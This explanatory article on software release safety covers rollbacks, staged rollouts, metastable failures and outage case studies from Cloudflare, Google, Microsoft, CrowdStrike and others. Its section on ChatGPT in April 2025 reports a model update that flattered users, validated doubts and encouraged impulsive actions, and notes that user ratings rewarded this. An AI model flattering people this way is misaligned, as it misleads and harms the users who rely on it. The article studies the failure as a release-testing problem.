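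After a rollback, an automatic pipeline could release the same fault again within the hour, because every later version built on the faulty code also contains it. To prevent this, Asana, which makes work-management software, marks a range of releases as broken, including all future ones. Automatic releases resume only when a new version contains the fix.

Some companies credit automated rollback with large improvements. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that by January 2025, a year and a half into a programme to make releases safer, the hours in which incidents affected customers had fallen 90% from their peak. Slack saw "dramatic improvement in results" once it introduced automatic rollbacks (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety*, 2025). But the programme included other work, and measuring from the peak makes almost any improvement look larger.

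### What Stripe's 1,100 rollbacks show

In its letter for 2022, Stripe (2023) says that it deployed its core payments software 5,978 times that year. The pipeline automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%, or about three a day) because the new version failed the company's "acceptance criteria".

paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out that Stripe never said how many of these were false alarms. Without that number, the ratio fits very different situations. If all 1,100 alarms were real, nearly one release in five was faulty after passing all the tests. If only 5% of the releases were faulty and the pipeline caught every one, about 300 rollbacks were necessary and the other 800 removed healthy versions.

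With so many metrics, false alarms could easily account for the whole 18%. If each of 55,000 metrics independently gave a false alarm in one of every 270,000 healthy releases, about 18% of healthy releases would trigger at least one. This is only a guide to how strict each check would have to be, because Stripe's metrics surely overlap and the 55,000 figure comes from the following year's letter.

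The ratio also doesn't show how many faulty releases the pipeline missed. On 8 February 2024, a bad change reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic. The incident lasted six minutes, and the three most affected businesses had 39, 15 and 12 failed payments. Stripe called it the company's biggest incident of the year so far.

Even if most of the 1,100 were false alarms, Stripe may have chosen its thresholds well. An unnecessary rollback delays a release by perhaps an hour, while a missed fault can stop thousands of businesses from taking payments. But this reasoning assumes that rollbacks are safe. If the old version can't read the new version's data, a false alarm can cause an outage that the release would not have.

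### Data that the old version can't read

At AWS, the most common reason a release can't be rolled back is a change of *protocol*, the agreed form in which programs store data or exchange messages. Suppose a new version starts compressing the data it saves to disk. Once it has saved anything, the old version can't take over, because it can't decompress the data. During a staged rollout, servers still running the old version may fail to read the data even before anyone tries to roll back.

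The change can be as small as the shop's new login limit. In another example from AWS, servers send each other a short "heartbeat" message every five seconds to show that they are working, and a server closes the connection if it receives nothing for longer than that. If an engineer changes the interval to ten seconds, the old servers keep disconnecting the new ones during the release. A rollback also runs both versions at once, so it causes the same failures.

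AWS keeps rollback possible during a change of data format by using a *two-phase deployment*, in which every server can read the new format before any server writes it. In its example, a service needs to switch its stored data from XML to JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | XML | XML | |
| Phase 1, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | Original |
| Phase 2, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | Phase 1 |

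The same method works for the heartbeat. In the first phase, every server starts to tolerate a ten-second gap between messages but still sends one every five seconds. In the second phase, the servers start sending a message every ten seconds.

The method fails if even one server misses the first phase, because that server won't be able to read what the others write in the second. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers have the new version, so the team has to check the rest itself. Sandeep Pokkunuri, who wrote the article, once coordinated a protocol change across a very large number of DynamoDB servers and verified every one after each phase.

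After the second phase, the team can no longer roll back to the original version, because that version can't read JSON. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the phases, in case a problem with the first phase appears late. The team also has to keep the code that reads XML until it has rewritten every old record.

Amazon also tests rollbacks in advance by installing the new version on half of the servers in a test environment, then on the rest, and then going back to the old version in the same two steps. The test has to resemble a real release closely. In one case, each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side and the test missed errors that appeared in production.

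The DynamoDB team similarly rolls its software back on purpose and reruns its functional tests on the result. It does this because the state after a rollback might differ from the state before the release, as the team warns in a 2022 paper quoted by Willison (2022).

### Four ways to undo a change

Rolling back restores the software. What the software did in the meantime may need a different remedy, or have none.

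| Way of undoing | Example | What the team can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reversal | Faulty code, or a wrong login limit | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restoration from backup | Deleted customer records | Anything written since the last backup |
| Correction by a further action | A mistaken payment | Time, fees, and the money if the recipient has spent it |
| No remedy | Customers' addresses sent to strangers | Their privacy |

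A single release can need four different remedies. Suppose an online shop installs a new checkout page that charges some cards twice, deletes the notes attached to old orders, and emails receipts to the wrong people. The pipeline can put the old page back in a minute. The shop then has to refund the second charges and restore the notes from a backup, and it can only apologise for the misdirected receipts.

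A team can't reliably tell from the size of an edit which remedy it will need. In paddo's example, a team adds a switch for returning to old code, then deletes a database column that the old code reads. Using the switch then restores code that no longer works. Mobile apps are also hard to roll back, because a company can't remove a version that people have already installed.

Engineers can sometimes make a change easier to undo. For example, they can hide records for a month before deleting them, which allows an exact reversal instead of a restoration from backup. For payments, paddo recommends writing the code for the correcting transaction in advance. A team can't prepare a remedy for disclosed data, so any check that could prevent the disclosure has to happen before the data leaves the system. A canary release would only reduce the number of people affected.

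### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called *prefixes*, and Cloudflare advertises to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws a prefix, connections to addresses in that block have no route and eventually time out.

Cloudflare's staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered such manual work on the live system risky and wrote a clean-up task to replace it, as part of a wider programme to make changes safer. The task was supposed to regularly fetch a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them.

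*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) shows the two pieces of code that failed together. The task's request included the parameter `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server limited its response to prefixes pending deletion only if the parameter had a value. Because it was empty, the server returned every customer prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
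|---|---|
| 17:46 | The release containing the task finishes |
| 17:56 | The task starts deleting prefixes |
| 18:13 | Cloudflare starts to look into failures on one of its own websites |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the task |
| 19:19 | Cloudflare tells customers how to restore some prefixes themselves |
| 20:30 | Engineers finish a release that restores prefixes whose settings survived |
| 21:08 | Engineers start sending the missing settings to every machine |
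| 23:03 | The last prefixes return |

The task ran for 50 minutes and withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes. It worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. At the same pace, it would have needed almost two and a half more hours to withdraw the rest.

Repairing the damage took more than four additional hours. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes.

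The repair was slow because the task had left prefixes in three states. The task withdrew prefixes and also deleted *service bindings*, the settings that connect a prefix to the Cloudflare products a customer uses.

- Most of the affected customers had lost only the advertisement of their prefixes, and could switch it back on in Cloudflare's dashboard.
- Some had also lost part of their bindings, so they could restore some prefixes but not others.
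- Some had lost all their bindings and could restore nothing themselves. Cloudflare had to send their settings again to every machine on the edge of its network.

By about 20:20, engineers had restored some 800 prefixes. The remaining 300 or so took until 23:03.

Stopping the task exactly reversed the change, but restoring the prefixes was harder because Cloudflare had no ready copy of the earlier state. The database that recorded what customers had asked for also controlled the live network, so each deletion changed both the record and the network. Cloudflare plans to take snapshots of the database and release them in stages, like code, so that engineers can return to an earlier snapshot almost immediately. It also plans a *circuit breaker*, which would halt changes automatically if prefixes were disappearing too fast or if too many were disappearing.

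The faulty code had passed review and testing and entered the codebase 15 days earlier. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that deletes customers' data without being asked. The test data also wasn't realistic enough to reveal the mistake. A plan-then-apply step might have caught it, since the first list for approval would have contained every prefix that customers had brought to Cloudflare.

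### Overloads that outlast their cause

A rollback can also succeed, with all the data intact, and still leave the service down. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock overloads a system, which stays overloaded after the shock has passed. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), using examples from years of running large systems. Brooker welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and hospital planners have long known about problems of this kind.

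*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers put a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. Suppose a faulty release empties the cache. All 3,000 requests a second then go to the database, which is so overloaded that they time out, and nothing refills the cache. Restoring the old version doesn't fix this, because the cache is still empty and the database is still overloaded.

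The most common cause of a lasting overload is *retries*, when programs repeat requests that failed. Charapko (2024) describes an imaginary service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. It is certain to recover from an overload only if normal demand is below 500. These numbers fit a service whose users' programs retry each failed request once.

| Situation | New requests per second | Retries | Total | Capacity |
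|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 750 | 0 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Trigger removed, but every request still fails once | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Engineers turn away some users | 450 | 450 | 900 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the original fault is gone, but the service still receives more requests than it can handle, so requests keep failing and programs keep retrying them. To break the loop, engineers have to reduce demand enough that the service can handle every request and its retry. In the third row, the backlog can clear, the retries stop, and engineers can gradually let the other users back in.

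Huang and colleagues express the safe level as a formula:

*C*<sub>stable</sub> = *C*<sub>norm</sub> / (*w*<sub>L</sub> × *w*<sub>C</sub>)

Here *C*<sub>norm</sub> is the normal capacity, *w*<sub>L</sub> is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and *w*<sub>C</sub> is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. With one retry and no loss of capacity, the safe level is 1,000 / (2 × 1) = 500. With two retries it falls to 333, and with unlimited retries no level is safe. Companies rarely run their services below the safe level, because that would leave a lot of expensive equipment idle.

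A fast rollback can still prevent a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues prove that the system will recover if, while the trigger lasts, the feedback multiplies the load by less than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. In Charapko's example, that ratio is 1,000 / 750, or 1.33, so the service recovers by itself if the pipeline removes the faulty version before retries have increased the load by a third. A rollback that waits twenty minutes for a person's approval may come too late.

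Metastable failures are uncommon but severe. Huang (2022) identifies 21 in a search of over 600 public incident reports, adds one from inside Twitter, and finds that such failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade. The reports were often vague, so the researchers had to judge what counted.

Engineers' errors, including faulty releases and latent bugs, made up about 45% of the triggers, so many of these failures began with a change that a team might try to roll back. In April 2011, a change to AWS's network configuration led to an outage of almost 67 hours. Engineers rolled back the configuration, but they also reduced the load, changed a policy and added capacity. The congestive collapse at EC2 in October 2025 also continued after engineers repaired the DNS records.

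A pipeline therefore shouldn't treat a completed rollback as a recovery. It needs to keep measuring the service afterwards and, if the overload continues, call an engineer or start turning away requests. Some teams may also be able to predict the conditions under which a service is vulnerable, and could then add capacity or limit retries before a risky release. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) makes such predictions by combining mathematical models, simulations and service emulators.

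## Which changes pass every stage and fail later?

A bad change can pass every stage of a well-run rollout if its faulty code never runs during the rollout, if its harm takes longer to appear than the soak time, or if the harm doesn't show up in anything the team measures. A larger canary wouldn't help in any of these cases. Rollback is often harder too, because the team may have built many other changes on top of the faulty one by the time it fails.

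### Code that didn't run: Google Cloud, June 2025

Requests to Google Cloud's programming interfaces go through Service Control, which checks that each is authorised and within the customer's usage limits, or *quotas*. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every region. Google traced the crashes to a feature it had released two weeks earlier, according to its incident report, which Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

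On 29 May, Google began releasing an extra quota check in Service Control, region by region. The faulty part of the new code could run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. The rollout therefore showed only that Service Control still worked when the faulty part didn't run.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no instructions for handling the error, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

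| Time since the crashes began | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers start work on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A switch that turns off the faulty code is ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest large region recovers |

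The public notice was late because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. The large region was slow to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some of the load to other databases.

Google thinks a *feature flag* would have prevented the outage, and wrote that with one "the issue would have been caught in staging". A feature flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off without a new release, so a team can install the code everywhere with the feature off, then turn it on for a few customers at a time. Google normally starts with its own internal projects.

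That would be true only if somebody had also used a policy with blank fields in staging, because the new check could have run without crashing on a properly completed policy. A flag would still have limited the damage if the feature had been on for only a few projects on 12 June. But by then, two weeks after the release, Google might already have turned it on for everyone.

*Fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately give a program bad data or break something it depends on, would have supplied the missing condition. A test that gave Service Control a policy with blank fields would have crashed it within seconds. But somebody has to think of testing blank fields, or use a tool that generates many kinds of bad data.

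Google promised to test error handling better and to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It also plans to make Service Control *fail open*, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. This makes sense for quota checks, because a customer who briefly exceeds a quota usually does little harm, but it would be dangerous for authorisation checks.

### Load that never arrived: Microsoft 365, November 2026

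Microsoft's outage of November 2026 also began with dormant code, but this time the missing condition was a certain level of load. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, couldn't reach their mailboxes for at least part of that time. Teams, SharePoint and many other services also had problems.

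The change was a July fix for the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online. It introduced *lock contention*, in which work queues for the same lock. The queue can grow longer on a machine with more processor cores. Under heavy load, the contention exhausted the servers' memory and processing power.

Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores, although software that copes on a weak machine usually copes on a strong one. Microsoft (2026) explained in its final report that the defect was also specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. It therefore could not have shown up on the standard version of Windows running elsewhere.

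The fix ran worldwide for about four months before three conditions coincided:

- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
- Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers even this combination within normal operating limits. The two versions of its report give different causes for the missing capacity. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) relays the preliminary explanation, an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If the final report is right, one of the triggers was a change that could have gone through a gate. But an ordinary capacity check would probably have approved it, because the service had "sufficient capacity headroom", according to the preliminary report (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames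 Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix*, 2026).

*Microsoft's outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the outage. In New York time, the move happened at roughly 8:20 pm and the outage began at 11:20 the next morning. Watching the gateway for 12 hours after the move, the longest wait in AWS's release schedule, would have ended at 8:20 am, before most of North America started work. A 12-hour wait can miss the busiest part of the day, just as an overnight canary can.

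Once servers began to fail, the automatic response made things worse by moving traffic from each unresponsive server to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on each remaining server, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive.

Restarting them didn't help, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, much as happens in the metastable failures that persist after a rollback. Microsoft also had no recent release to undo. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage publicly, said the company's normal rollback, feature flags and "flighting" (releasing to small groups first) couldn't quickly reverse such an old change. Engineers had to write an update that restored the code's earlier behaviour and install it on one group of servers after another, which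 took roughly 15 hours.

Google's switch reached every region in 40 minutes because engineers had built it along with the new feature and it still worked two weeks later. A team could keep such a switch for every change, but would then have to maintain the old code as well as the new. Each switch also doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten independent switches give 1,024, far more than most teams would test.

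The outage also did some permanent damage. On 16 November, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) told readers their email wasn't lost. The final report, released four days later, said some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

The most direct remedy is to load-test on the same kinds of machine as production, with some capacity removed and a busy day's traffic. Netzwoche's *Microsoft ruft nach M365-Ausfall "Code Red" aus* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also working on recovery, having declared an internal "Code Red", and wants to be able to fix major disruptions within an hour. Some of the planned work runs into 2027.

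### A crash after the health checks: Azure Front Door, October 2025

In the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, servers ran the faulty configuration during the rollout but crashed only after passing their health checks. Azure Front Door receives traffic for customers' websites at locations around the world. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the outage lasted more than eight hours and affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company.

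According to Microsoft's final review, the safety checks ran and the servers passed them. In its preliminary explanation, reported by CRN, Microsoft had instead said that a software defect let a faulty customer configuration through.

The customer's settings were valid, but the customer had made a series of changes while Microsoft was running two versions of the control plane. The two versions together produced data that the servers couldn't process correctly. Microsoft hadn't tested every feature across different versions. The bad data moved through the stages in minutes.

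| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The customer makes the final change |
| 15:36 | The configuration reaches a pre-production stage |
| 15:39 | It has reached most sites |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash, in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks further configuration changes |
| 15:45 | The failure has spread to sites worldwide |
| 00:05 | The service recovers |

The system waited about a minute between stages and continued if the servers were healthy. But the servers processed part of the new data in the background and crashed about five minutes after receiving it. The stages were in the right order, and the pre-production servers crashed first, but by then most of the world had the same configuration.

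The rollout counted as successful, so the system automatically saved the faulty configuration as the last known good one before the first crash. Rolling back to the latest snapshot would therefore have restored the fault. Engineers needed a version without the bad data before they could recover the service, which they did in phases to avoid overloading the sites.

A six-minute wait at the first stage would have stopped this rollout before it reached any live site. Microsoft also made servers finish processing a configuration before reporting themselves healthy. This is better than a longer wait alone because it still works if the processing takes ten minutes instead of five.

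The company also added stages and longer waits. Afterwards, a configuration change took about 45 minutes to reach every site, instead of five to ten. Customers notice this delay because they use the same system to block attacks and redirect visitors away from a broken server.

Waiting longer before saving a snapshot as "known good" would not delay releases. If the system waited an hour, a slow fault would have time to appear before it contaminated the snapshot. However, one snapshot covers many customers, so rolling back to an hour-old copy would also undo all their good changes from the last hour.

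### Harm that looked like success: ChatGPT, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The harm began immediately, but no error count could detect it, because delivering a flattering answer causes no software error.

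According to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update passed safety tests and automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The company then ran an *A/B test*, which works much like a canary release but compares users' ratings and usage. The people who got the new model seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was poorly suited to finding it. Many people like being agreed with, so a more flattering model can get better ratings. The company had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thinks weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but still would not have measured harm.

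Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the test results and the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and public reaction had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to have volunteers try models before general release. Volunteers can describe problems that the team hasn't thought to measure, but they may be more experienced and more sceptical than the users whom flattery harms most.

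### Complaints that tests couldn't reproduce: Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, to three separate changes. Anthropic had made them to the settings, instructions and software around the underlying model, which had not itself become worse.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
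| Less reasoning before each answer by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change reduced the agent's reasoning to shorten waits that annoyed users. Anthropic's tests suggested that this would make the agent much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind the loss of capability. Many preferred the slower and more capable setting, so Anthropic restored it.

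The second change was supposed to remove the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every later step, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

To trigger the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several steps. Engineers can skip the wait by moving the program's clock forward in the test. But they also have to check whether the agent still has its earlier reasoning, because an agent that has lost its reasons for editing a file can keep working without reporting an error.

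Anthropic tested the third change internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Running the original evaluations for longer would probably not have revealed the drop, because they didn't measure what had become worse.

User reports exposed all three problems, but slowly. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell them apart from the usual complaints. Its staff were also not always using the same version of the product as its customers. Anthropic has since said it will run broader evaluations on every change to the model's instructions, have more of its staff use the public version, and use soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the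 model less capable.

### What the remedies cost in delay

Most of these remedies delay a release by much less than the months it would have taken for the Microsoft 365 failure to appear. The figures below are rough estimates unless a company published them.

| Remedy | Delay to each release | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Up to 5 extra working days, if turning on the feature follows AWS's full schedule | The condition must occur while few users have the feature |
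| Fault injection | Minutes, once engineers have written the test | Somebody or some tool must produce the right fault |
| Production-like load test | Hours, if suitable machines are free | The test must match the hardware, traffic and lost capacity |
| Longer soak | About 35 to 40 minutes at Azure Front Door | The harm must appear during the wait and in a metric |
| Trial with volunteers | Days or weeks | Volunteers must notice the harm and report it |
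| User reports after release | None | Users suffer the harm until the company acts |

Longer soaks are an especially inefficient way to catch failures caused by rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a gateway is short of capacity on 5% of days and receives another service's traffic on 2% of days. If these are independent, both happen on one day in 1,000, so a team would wait almost three years on average to see them together. A load test can create the same combination in an afternoon.

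The wait also delays good changes, including repairs. If a company had responded to the Microsoft 365 outage by making every change soak for four months, it would have left known security holes open for that long. Changes would also have piled up into larger releases, as they do when they wait for an approval board.

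## Why do some changes reach every server at once?

Companies that release code in stages often send other changes to every server within seconds, because they have a separate, faster route for configuration and data. Some changes need that speed, but engineers also use the route for clean-ups, internal tools and routine data files, many of which could go out more slowly.

### Why companies build a faster route

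Cloudflare, which withdrew customers' prefixes by mistake in February 2026, sends new settings by a fast route called Quicksilver. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, Quicksilver carries a new setting to 90% of the company's servers within seconds. New software goes out more slowly, first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and the release system can remove it automatically if it detects an anomaly.

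Security companies have a good reason to want to update every server quickly. A rule that blocks a new attack protects only the servers that have it, and attackers can move on to the others.

Some settings also have to be the same everywhere. If a customer buys a larger quota and half the regions still have the old one, the same program will work in one place and fail in another. Google's systems copied the faulty quota policy of June 2025 to every region within seconds. Routing is similar, because data can cross a network only if the machines along the way have consistent information about where to send it.

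Emergency switches have to act fast too. A *kill switch*, which turns off a malfunctioning feature, would be little use if it took four or five working days to reach every region. But the system that delivers the switch can deliver a mistake just as quickly.

Machine-generated files often skip staged rollout because nobody thinks of them as changes. A program that produces a new file every five minutes makes 288 versions a day, and no engineer decides to release any particular one. The deliberate change may have been to the program that writes the file or to the database that program reads.

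### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. The model bases its estimate on traits of the request, called *features*, which are specified in a file. Cloudflare was regenerating this file every five minutes and sending it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

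Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which engineers were rolling out gradually:

1. At 11:05 UTC, they began giving database users explicit access to a second set of tables. This was part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without specifying which database to look in. On updated machines, the answer now included the second set as well, so the file contained duplicates.
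3. The file went to every server. It had more than 200 features, the most that the bot software would accept.
4. The newer version of Cloudflare's *proxy*, the program that handles visitors' requests, didn't handle this error. It crashed, and visitors got error pages.

Cloudflare described the query's output as "more than doubling", but going from the usual number of about 60 features to over 200 is more than tripling. The company doesn't explain the discrepancy in its account.

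The gradual rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database cluster had run the query, so the whole network would fail, recover and fail again. If engineers had updated a quarter of the database machines, and the query was equally likely to run on any machine, the entire network would have had the fault about a quarter of the time. An ordinary canary release at the same stage would have confined the fault to a quarter of the service. Comparing one web server with another wouldn't have pointed to the database, because they all received the same file.

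Engineers suspected an attack because the failures came and went, which internal errors don't usually do. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also went down then, but this turned out to be a coincidence. The failures became constant only once every database machine had the new permissions.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Engineers first concentrated on a storage service that was failing because of the problem, and they were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and the fast route let them send an old, working file to every server by 14:30. Some services needed restarting and didn't recover until 17:06.

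Cloudflare was still moving customers from an older proxy, which didn't crash on the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real people, and an alarm that counted only server errors could have missed the problem.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks. Engineers began raising the limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, releasing the change in stages.

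The staged rollout worked as intended and revealed a small problem. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which has no stages.

They followed the standard procedure for the company's kill switch, which had worked in earlier incidents. But the test tool depended on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the kill switch on that type before. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule but then looked for its results, which didn't exist. This bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the bug affected sites using both the older proxy and a standard set of firewall rules, and that these sites accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

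| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to spread |
| 08:48 | It has reached every server |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic recovers |

A brief canary would very probably have caught this fault, because nearly every request to an affected site failed and the alerts came within three minutes. Releasing the change slowly would also have had almost no downside. The React fix was urgent, but the change that turned off the test tool could have gone through the same stages as the larger memory limit.

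Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) is more forgiving, arguing that any change can break a system but a company can't treat every change the same, so engineers have to judge the risk in advance and will sometimes be wrong. Cloudflare's engineers probably saw this change as routine. That is a good reason to make staged rollout the default, because judging the risk correctly then matters less.

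After the November outage, Cloudflare told hundreds of customers that it would stop single updates from causing such widespread harm, but it hadn't finished that work by 5 December.

### CrowdStrike, Facebook and Firebase

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike was also releasing code more gradually than configuration. It installs a program called a *sensor* on customers' computers to detect attacks. New sensor code went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", the data files that specify what the sensor looks for, was not released in stages.

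CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The file made the sensor check a 21st piece of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the crash affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of Windows machines, and the disrupted organisations included hospitals and airlines.

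CrowdStrike had trusted the file on weak evidence: a stress test in March, a program that validates new files, and four successful releases of the same type of content. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that the test and the earlier releases had all used a "wildcard", which matches anything, for the 21st item, so the sensor never had to read that item. The validation program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items.

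CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those already stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. The company has since added a canary, successively larger groups and a soak time for these files, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a command issued during routine maintenance. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the *backbone*, the network that links the company's data centres, but it disconnected all of it. Facebook had a tool that was supposed to block harmful commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021). Because the command acted on the whole backbone at once, engineers had no smaller stage in which to notice the mistake.

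An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw themselves from the internet if they can't reach a data centre, which is sensible when one of them has a bad connection. This time they all withdrew at once, so nobody could look up Facebook's addresses. The outage also broke the tools engineers would have used to investigate, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook still thinks the security is worth the delay.

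The most recent example involves a kill switch in Google's Firebase Analytics, which many iPhone apps contain. The software fetches settings from Google so that the company can turn off a faulty feature remotely. Google removes settings it no longer needs, and on 28 September 2026 an engineer deleted one in a two-line change but left a pointer to it. Apps that followed the pointer crashed.

*Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026* (Mourits and Kahn, 2026) explains that the change passed the existing tests and went out worldwide because kill switches go out worldwide. Google served the bad settings for 2 hours and 11 minutes. Each active user typically had one crash, after which the app returned to its earlier settings. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)* that thousands of apps crashed and some had over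 5,000 times their normal number of crashes.

Google's status dashboards stayed green throughout because they mainly measured the health of servers, and the servers were successfully delivering a bad file. A canary that used the same measurements would have passed the file. Reports from app developers alerted the engineers about 18 minutes after the release, so to catch the problem, a canary would have needed to monitor crashes on phones and wait perhaps half an hour.

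| Outage | What went everywhere | Need for speed | Why the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot-detection data | New bots appear often | The stages covered the database, not the file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | None apparent | Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Data for spotting attacks | Possible new attack methods | Tests and validator shared a blind spot |
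| Facebook, 2021 | Capacity assessment | None apparent | The audit tool had a bug |
| Firebase, 2026 | Removal of an old setting | None apparent | Tests didn't detect the leftover pointer |

### How Cloudflare closed the gap

Cloudflare put most other work aside for a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 but finished slightly late, in the spring. When it announced the plan, the company conceded that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

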